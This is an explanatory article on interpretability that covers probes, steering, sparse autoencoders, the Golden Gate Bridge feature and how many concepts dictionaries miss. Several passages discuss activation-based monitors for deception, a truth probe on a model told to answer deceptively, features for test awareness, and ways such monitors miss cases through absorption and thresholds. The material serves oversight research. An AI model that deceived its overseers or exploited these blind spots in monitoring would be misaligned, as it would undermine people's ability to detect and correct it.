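# Reading concepts from model activations: what can and cannot be recovered from the middle layers of a language model

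## What activations are and what it means to read a concept from them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. These can encode much more than the words themselves, such as that a passage concerns a particular bridge, that the coming reply will be a refusal, or that the conversation looks like a test. Reading a concept from activations means working out from the numbers whether the concept is present and how strongly. This work is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

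Much of the interest in reading activations comes from safety. A model's activations may contain information that its written output leaves out, so an accurate reading would give overseers a second source of evidence. Current methods read some concepts well but miss a great many others.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the text "The fog hid the Golden Gate", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example assumes each word is one token. The model then replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers from a lookup table. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

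The lists then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, such as from "Golden" to "Gate". The other part, a small network called an MLP, processes each token's list separately. Each part adds its output to the token's list, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the 4,096 numbers in that list for one token at one layer. Six tokens and 32 layers give 192 activations, or close to 800,000 numbers.

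*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that a token's list holds hardly any information at the first layer beyond which token it is. At the last layer, multiplying the residual stream by a fixed matrix gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. After "Gate", for example, "Bridge" should score high. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

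Most researchers look for concepts in the intermediate layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared activations from every depth of three models on a benchmark of language tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for safety-related concepts. In one 28-layer model, methods for reading and changing refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15.

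An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that activations come to represent a single interpretation of the input by the middle layers. The researchers put an artificial blend of two country names into an ordinary sentence and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other. In the last few layers, activations shift towards representing the choice of the next token. Still, nobody has fully explained why simple methods work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem because existing theory predicts simple structure at the final layer.

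### Directions and superposition

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, say (2, 1, −1), and suppose the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0) stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. The dot product of the two measures how much of the pattern the activation contains. Multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0

A different activation, (−1, 0.5, 3), gives −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. By this measure, the first activation contains the bridge concept and the second does not. A fixed pattern like this is called a direction because its three numbers can be drawn as an arrow in space. A linear probe, the simplest kind of trained detector, computes the same kind of weighted sum, using weights learned from labelled examples.

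With three numbers, there can be only three directions at right angles to one another, and with 4,096 numbers, only 4,096. Models represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts with directions that are almost at right angles. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, builds on this hypothesis.

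Packing concepts together this way causes interference. Suppose fog has the direction (0, 0.28, 0.96), which overlaps slightly with the bridge direction. An activation that holds only fog, at strength 5, is (0, 1.4, 4.8). Its dot product with the bridge direction is 1.12, so a detector set to fire at 1 would falsely detect a bridge. These errors stay tolerable because the overlaps can be much smaller with thousands of dimensions, and only a few concepts are active at a time. Weak concepts are still hard to detect because interference from strong ones can hide their signal. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, to try to separate the packed concepts.

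Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that two open models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months each in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Even so, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) point out, someone who only wants to detect Tuesday can still use the one direction that points at Tuesday.

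The positions between days on the circle may not mean anything. Anthropic suggested testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favour a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) ran tests of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation around the circle by about 6 degrees at most, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. At least for weekdays, which are discrete to begin with, the circle looks more like seven separate points arranged in a ring.

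### Present, extractable, used

"The model represents X" can mean that information about X is present in the activations, that a given method can extract it, or that the model uses it to produce its output. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Presence is the weakest of them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in models of the standard design, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so information about the whole prompt is present there. The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random initial weights have zero probability of falling in. It is not zero for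 all weights, because at least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, and training by gradient descent cannot move the weights into that zero-probability set. A search through about five billion pairs of real prompts found no pair with the same activation.

The same group turned the theorem into an algorithm. It takes the activations of every token at one layer and recovers the text from left to right. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. It recovered every token in a test on the small model GPT-2 with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. The text can in principle be recovered from the last token's activation alone, but the group left an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the parts of a language model are not invertible in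 the strict mathematical sense; the property holds only when the inputs are restricted to real text.

None of this makes the concepts readable. The algorithm matches activations to text without interpreting them, and it returns only the prompt, which an overseer usually has already. If the activations determine the text, they also determine everything that anyone could compute from the text, including whether its number of letters is prime. In that sense, almost every concept is present in almost every activation. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information about the input. But a concept's presence in this sense is almost no evidence of what the model has worked out for itself.

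Whether a concept can be read from activations depends on the method and on how the concept is defined. The standard example is a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The first probes did worse because the researchers had chosen the wrong concept, though the result could have been mistaken for proof that the activations did not encode the board in any simple form.

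A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use. Information accumulates in the residual stream, and training removes it only when removal helps, so many by-products remain for a probe to find. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) built artificial tasks in which a certain property was useless, and probes still extracted it with high accuracy. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3 14B could often identify the broader category a word belonged to, but changing the directions they had found only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

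The circle of months is more instructive because researchers know what the model does instead. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, in the same base-10 code it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round its circle. The researchers showed this by copying part of an activation from the month question into a plain addition problem. The model then tended to output 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* had concluded that a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, does use its circles for such questions. The newer, finer-grained experiments suggest that the circle holds the month given in the question and the month in the answer, while the model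 does the arithmetic elsewhere.

### Steering as a test of use

Copying parts of activations is one of several tests that intervene on the model instead of only observing it. The simplest is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activation, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from the reading. Adding three times the bridge direction to (2, 1, −1) gives (3.8, 3.4, −1) and raises the bridge reading from 2 to 5. If the model then starts to write about the bridge, the direction has some influence on its behaviour. Researchers also subtract directions to see what the model can no longer do.

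Any large enough push to the activations will change the output, so the test needs a comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions and a check that the output still makes sense. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did both in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top hundred features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%,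 and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

Most of the features this probe gave the most weight to therefore had little to do with the answers. The shared features are also hard to name. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", which is about equally consistent with a signal for truth and a signal for saying "True". Steering can show that a direction affects the output without establishing what the direction means.

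The effect of moving an activation also depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the weekday circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps, but the same movement at layer 28, close to the output, changed it much more smoothly. In a deletion test, a model that does its task just as well after a property is removed did not need that property. Worse performance is less informative because, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* warns, removing a property can damage other things, so the property may still not have mattered.

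### Scoring a detector

A reading meant for oversight has to work as a detector, which gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose a detector of deception scores four deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Recall is the share of deceptive replies it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies it flags. Both depend on the threshold: lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises recall from 75% to 100% and the false positive rate from 20% to 40%.

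| Threshold | Deceptive replies flagged | Recall | Honest replies flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random deceptive reply scores above a random honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

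A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when true cases are rare. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 replies contain 100 deceptive ones. At the middle threshold, the detector catches about 75 of them and raises 19,980 false alarms. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce 999 false alarms.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision, the share of a detector's firings that are correct. One can estimate precision by reading the texts on which the detector fired, but estimating recall also requires finding the cases it missed, which takes a separate way of identifying the concept in a large body of text. Anthropic found recall much harder to measure for its own features.

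### Four fractions

Claims about how much of a model a method can read usually come as a percentage, but at least four different percentages are in use, and the same method can score differently on each. Suppose a model represents a million concepts, 200 of which are active on a certain token, and a method can recognise 10,000 of the million. The method covers 1% of the model's concepts. If it recognises mostly common concepts, it might still identify 150 of the 200 active ones, or 75%. It might rebuild 65% of the variation in the activations, and the model might keep 90% of its performance when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

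Of the four, the share of all concepts would be the most useful for oversight, but nobody can calculate it because nobody knows the total. Templeton and colleagues, whose largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains and thought they were likely "orders of magnitude short". On average, fewer than 300 of the dictionary's entries were active on any one token, but the model itself could have had more concepts active.

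Variance explained is a common measure, perhaps because it is easy to calculate. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the rebuilt activations' squared error to the squared error from guessing the average activation every time. An error of 35 against 100 gives 0.65, and Templeton and colleagues report at least that much for all three of their dictionaries. The measure gives more weight to larger components of the activations, regardless of their effect on the model's behavior. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the component of Claude's activations tied to words the model is ready to say never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Yet removing the strongest directions of that kind across enough layers reduced accuracy on questions that take two steps of silent reasoning from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

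The same experiment shows why the share of performance kept should be reported together with the task it was measured on. With those directions removed, the model still judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. At most positions in ordinary text, its next-word prediction changed far less than on the reasoning questions. Testing the model only on ordinary text would therefore have suggested that it had lost little of importance.

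## The Golden Gate Bridge: finding a landmark with a sparse autoencoder

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They had not set out to find a bridge. They had trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and the bridge turned up among millions of entries. Eight months earlier the same team had made the method work on a model with a single layer, and nobody knew whether it would carry over to a commercial one. (The paper reached the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026.)

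The team used the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream also has fewer numbers per token than an MLP's hidden layer, so training took less compute.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates a strength for every feature:

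fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here i is the feature's number, wᵢ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and the dot stands for the dot product. The bias bᵢ is a single number that raises or lowers the result. ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, so a feature is either off or active with a positive strength.

The decoder then adds up the active features:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

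Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, F is the number of features, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a list of numbers that stays the same for every activation.

This example uses the bridge direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the fog direction (0, 0.28, 0.96) from the previous section, plus a cooking feature with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). For simplicity, each feature's encoder weights equal its direction, and c is zero. The activation is (2, 3, 2).

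| Feature | Dot product with the activation | Bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3.6 | −0.6 | 3 |
| Fog | 2.76 | −0.76 | 2 |
| Cooking | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The bridge and fog directions overlap, so each concept inflates the other's dot product, and the negative biases take most of that back. The decoder gives

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.28, 0.96) = (1.8, 2.96, 1.92)

which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.04² + 0.08² = 0.048.

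Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = average over activations of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, while leaving the decoder's output unchanged.

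The directions in the example all have length 1, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.548. Switching off the fog feature would reduce the penalty by 0.2 but raise the squared error from 0.048 to 4.4, so the loss is lower with the feature on. If λ were above about 2.2, the loss would be lower with it off. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of entries.

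They trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Some features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the "34 million" dictionary had roughly 12 million working features.

The training loss includes no measure of meaning. The team had no accepted way to measure a dictionary's quality directly, so they used the loss as a stand-in, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have features that people could interpret. Training produces a set of numbered directions, and someone still has to work out what each one represents.

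### Naming feature 31,164,353

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, the top examples were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments also activated it, but more weakly.

To test the name, the team drew about 1,000 activations of the feature from the autoencoder's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade how well each text fitted it. A 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text it fired on, a 2 that the text was only loosely related to the bridge or was near related text, a 1 that the connection was vague or distant, and a 0 that the bridge was irrelevant to the whole passage. Grades were high for strong activations and fell as the activations weakened. The researchers also checked a number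 of examples by hand. They acknowledged that they picked this feature, and three others they graded the same way, because they were straightforward to interpret.

This grading measures precision, and the team had only a basic check of recall. They fed the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. A detector for the English words "Golden Gate" would have failed both tests, so the feature must track something closer to the landmark.

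The researchers tested a feature for errors in code more strictly. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero. It did not fire when they put the same misspelling into ordinary English prose to check whether it was only detecting typos. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count near misses of this kind as stronger evidence for a feature's name than any collection of texts that fit the name.

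Automated grades also require some caution. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons (individual units in the model's MLPs), and Claude 3 Opus could describe the features much better. But Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss work in which autoencoders trained on models with random weights got average scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. A good score can therefore reflect structure that was there before the model learned anything.

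### Holding the feature at ten times its maximum

The researchers also used steering to test how features affect the model's output. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength and asked ordinary questions, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

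Anthropic then put the altered model online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

This was a fair test of the name, since the researchers had chosen it from texts on which the feature was active and then steered the model on prompts where it was not. But the steering was extremely strong. If 3 is the highest strength the bridge feature ever reaches in the example above, holding it at 30 adds 27 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activation, which becomes (18.2, 24.6, 2) and is more than seven times as long as before. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an edited activation may be unlike anything the model produces on its own, in which case the result is evidence about the edit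 and not about normal processing. The demonstration showed that very strong steering along this direction produces talk of the bridge, but not what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

When the researchers held the code-error feature at a large negative value and gave the model a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code correctly. These results are hard to explain if the feature only happens to accompany errors.

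### Neighbours and splitting

Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features are by the cosine similarity of their directions, which for directions of length 1 is the dot product (0.224 for the bridge and fog in the example). They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, near the bridge feature. The features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County were further away, and those for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc, were further still. The dictionary was trained without a map or labels, so this is some evidence that it reflects how the model itself organises places.

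In a larger dictionary, one feature can split into several with more specific meanings, which is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had a single San Francisco feature. The middle one had two in its place and the largest had eleven, all close to the original direction. Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that the smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest.

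Splitting happens because of the sparsity penalty in the loss. Suppose the activation for a text about Alcatraz contains "San Francisco" at strength 3 and "prison" at strength 4, and the two directions are at right angles. Using both features gives a penalty of 7λ. A single Alcatraz feature that points along their weighted sum can rebuild the same activation at strength 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the penalty is only 5λ. A dedicated feature therefore lowers the loss whenever a combination is common enough and the dictionary has room.

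The San Francisco feature may therefore now fail to fire on a text about a place in San Francisco. Researchers call this absorption. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation goes wrong, describes it as a case where a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature fires instead. This is a serious problem for anyone using a feature as an alarm, because the concept can be present even when the feature doesn't fire. An overseer watching a "deception" feature could miss a particular type of deception that has its own feature.

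Splitting also makes it harder to say what share of a model's concepts a dictionary covers. San Francisco counts as one concept in one dictionary and eleven in another, and neither count is wrong. However finely concepts are divided, even the largest dictionary misses some, including many London boroughs that the model can name.

### The case against the name

In June 2024, Robert AIZI, who had worked on sparse autoencoders with another team, objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the bridge feature usually activates on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. AIZI compared naming a feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". In Anthropic's chart of the grades, most of the feature's activations were weak, and most of the weak ones had low grades. AIZI estimated by eye that fewer than 10% of the activations, and perhaps only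 1%, were strong enough for the name to fit. Claude 3 Opus had graded the bridge "irrelevant" to the median text that activated the feature.

This matters less for steering a model than for monitoring it. Someone steering a model can set the feature's strength as high as they like, so its weak activations play no part. For monitoring, AIZI imagined a system that shuts a model down when its code-error feature fires too often. Such a system would raise constant false alarms if it counted every activation, and would miss some real errors if it used a high threshold.

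Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They thought very weak activations were not especially meaningful, and had seen that rounding them down to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstructed activations much less accurate. They also argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that these activations fit the feature's name.

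*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several explanations for the weak activations. An activation's strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept, so that another San Francisco landmark activates the bridge feature weakly. The description of the feature might be slightly wrong. The autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere with each other. In the previous section, interference gave a false bridge reading of 1.12 on fog alone. The bias of −0.6 reduces that to only 0.52, so the bridge feature would still be active on a text that doesn't mention the bridge.

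A larger negative bias would stop the bridge feature from activating on fog, but it would also weaken the correct readings. At −1.2, the false 0.52 disappears and the true 3 drops to 2.4. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in its newer autoencoders with a function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets everything below it to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, the fog reading becomes 0 and the bridge reading stays at 3. This removes many weak activations, but it removes true ones as well as false ones, so AIZI's point about missed cases still stands.

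### Strong signals on a few tokens

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, December 2025) suggests that missed cases may be less of a problem than they seem. It examines how a concept's strength varies over the tokens of a text or the patches of an image, mostly using directions learned from labelled examples, for concepts such as joy in a piece of writing or a person in a photograph.

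Most tokens that belonged to a concept were hard to distinguish from tokens that did not. On one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one patch above that threshold, so the reliable signal was in a small number of very strong activations.

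The group therefore built a detector that flags a text or image if any token passes a high threshold. For most concepts, it worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's own activations could pass. Lower thresholds let in too much noise. The researchers scored detectors by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. On short texts labelled for emotion, this detector scored 0.45 and the best alternative scored 0.35. On a standard set of photographs, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present.

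They also have an explanation for the tail. Some attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) respond to a concept's direction and write the same direction back. A token that already scores high on the concept draws more from other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more. They proved that, in a simplified model, each such step multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by a factor greater than 1. If a few tokens already stand well above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. After many steps the leading tokens even out again, but real models seem to have too few layers for that. In real models, removing these heads shrank the gap between the tail and the other tokens more than removing random heads did.

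A detector can ignore nine-tenths of a concept's activations and still catch most of the texts containing that concept, because a text has many tokens and only one needs to activate strongly. This partly answers AIZI, but sparse autoencoders were an exception. Their features detected concepts competitively, but worked about equally well whether the detector used a small or large part of the tail. Goldberg and colleagues think the penalty in training may already have removed much of the noise. Setting the threshold also requires labelled examples, which are scarce for the rare behaviours that overseers worry about most.

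AIZI seems to be right about the name. "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature's strong activations, and anyone who uses the feature as a detector should set and state a threshold. Nobody has shown that the name also describes the weak activations, which make up most of the total.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, though the model that the method made famous is no longer available. *DECODE* calls them the most widely adopted framework for breaking a language model's internals into interpretable units. Outside researchers also no longer depend on a company's choice of examples. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders that McDougall and colleagues describe. It covers every layer of five open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and some of its dictionaries have a million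 features.

The list of known faults has also grown. Barez and colleagues list dead features, duplicates, splitting, absorption and instability, meaning that two training runs on the same model can produce different dictionaries. AIZI had already raised a version of this worry in 2024, after finding counterparts in the largest dictionary for only 7 of 22 safety-related features from the smallest. The count was rough because it relied on the features Anthropic had chosen to list.

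Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, have since traced one cause of instability to a few enormous activation values, which in some models put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Each training run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features, and those features then dominate any ranking by importance. Many of the features that had looked most important were therefore products of the training run. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. In the affected models, removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 that two runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

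Researchers have also become clearer about what the dictionaries are good for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. For a known concept, the natural alternative is a probe trained directly on the activations, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend always comparing the two.

Anthropic described its own practice in roughly these terms in June 2026. Its researchers start with transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the features that were active. Some of these features point to more general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use them as probes on other transcripts, or trace how they contributed to the behaviour.

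Reading features is still unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One experiment in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying the right turn out of ten (74% correct against 95%), because averaging loses the specific words.

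Anthropic has also begun to rely on a different tool, which turns an activation into a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which introduced the tool, said that sparse autoencoders had taught Anthropic's researchers a great deal but that their output is still complex and needs interpreting. Anthropic gave the new tool to its automated investigator when it examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.1 for its *System Card* (September 2026).

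## London boroughs: counting the concepts a dictionary misses

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 had no feature that the researchers could find.

The count is useful because it starts from concepts the model has demonstrably learned. Most measures of a sparse autoencoder start from the features it found, so they can't show which concepts are missing.

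To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt that ended with its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what activates each of the five strongest features. A person then judged whether any explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. For example, an explanation that mentioned mid-century physicists and added "especially Richard Feynman" only just counted, while one that mentioned physicists "such as" Feynman did not.

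This procedure misses a borough if its feature ranks sixth or has a vague explanation. It also accepts a feature based on its explanation, without checking that the feature fires whenever the borough comes up. The 60% is therefore the share of boroughs with a feature that someone could find, not a detector's recall.

A borough without its own feature may still be readable from several features together. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. This helps explain how a dictionary can rebuild activations reasonably well even when it lacks features for many concepts. It is less useful to an overseer, who would have to know which combination to look for.

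### Common concepts come first

Chemical elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had features, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. Templeton and colleagues then studied the pattern in four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose single-word names with few other meanings. To estimate frequency, they searched a sample resembling the training data for each name with a space on either side. The estimates are rough because a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb.

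In every category, the larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was about the same in each category, and was slightly below 1 divided by the dictionary's number of working features (those that were not dead).

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Working features | Even chance of a feature at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
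| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of working features, the three dictionaries followed nearly the same S-shaped curve. By this rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features.

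The training loss probably explains the pattern. A feature lowers the loss only on the tokens where it is active, so an entry used for a common concept usually lowers the total loss more than one used for a rare concept. Alternatively, the model itself may represent rare concepts less clearly. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because they trained the autoencoders on text very similar to the model's own training data. The borough results suggest that the autoencoder is the bottleneck, since the model had learned the boroughs well.

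Larger dictionaries would also need more data. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

### A billion concepts and 12 million features

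In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He presented this as the company's belief, and the essay gives no measurement or derivation to support it. He compared it with the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that figure includes dead features. The dictionary's 12 million working features would cover 1.2% of a billion concepts.

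A dictionary that small can still cover most of what is active at any moment, because some concepts are so much more common than others. Suppose the frequency of a concept is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the tenth most common concept appears a tenth as often as the most common. Many things follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, including words in ordinary text, and Templeton and colleagues speculated that it might lie behind their frequency curve. If the dictionary holds the 12 million most common concepts, its share of all occurrences is

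(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12,000,000) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

A sum of this kind up to n is very close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. The numerator is 16.88 and the denominator is 21.30, so the dictionary covers 79% of occurrences. If 200 concepts are active on an average token, the dictionary contains about 158 of them and misses 42.

| Most common concepts in the dictionary | Share of a billion concepts | Share of occurrences |
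|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 0.0024% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 12 million | 1.2% | 79% |
| 120 million | 12% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

Each further gain requires more features than the last. Going from 79% to 90% takes ten times as many features, and the final 10% takes another 880 million.

The 79% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet. The example generously assumes that each concept has exactly one feature and that every feature fires whenever its concept is present. Real dictionaries use several features for some concepts, as with San Francisco. The result also depends heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank, which nobody has measured for the concepts in a large model. If frequency fell as 1/rank^0.8, the same 12 million features would cover only 40% of occurrences, and with 1/rank^1.2 they would cover 98%.

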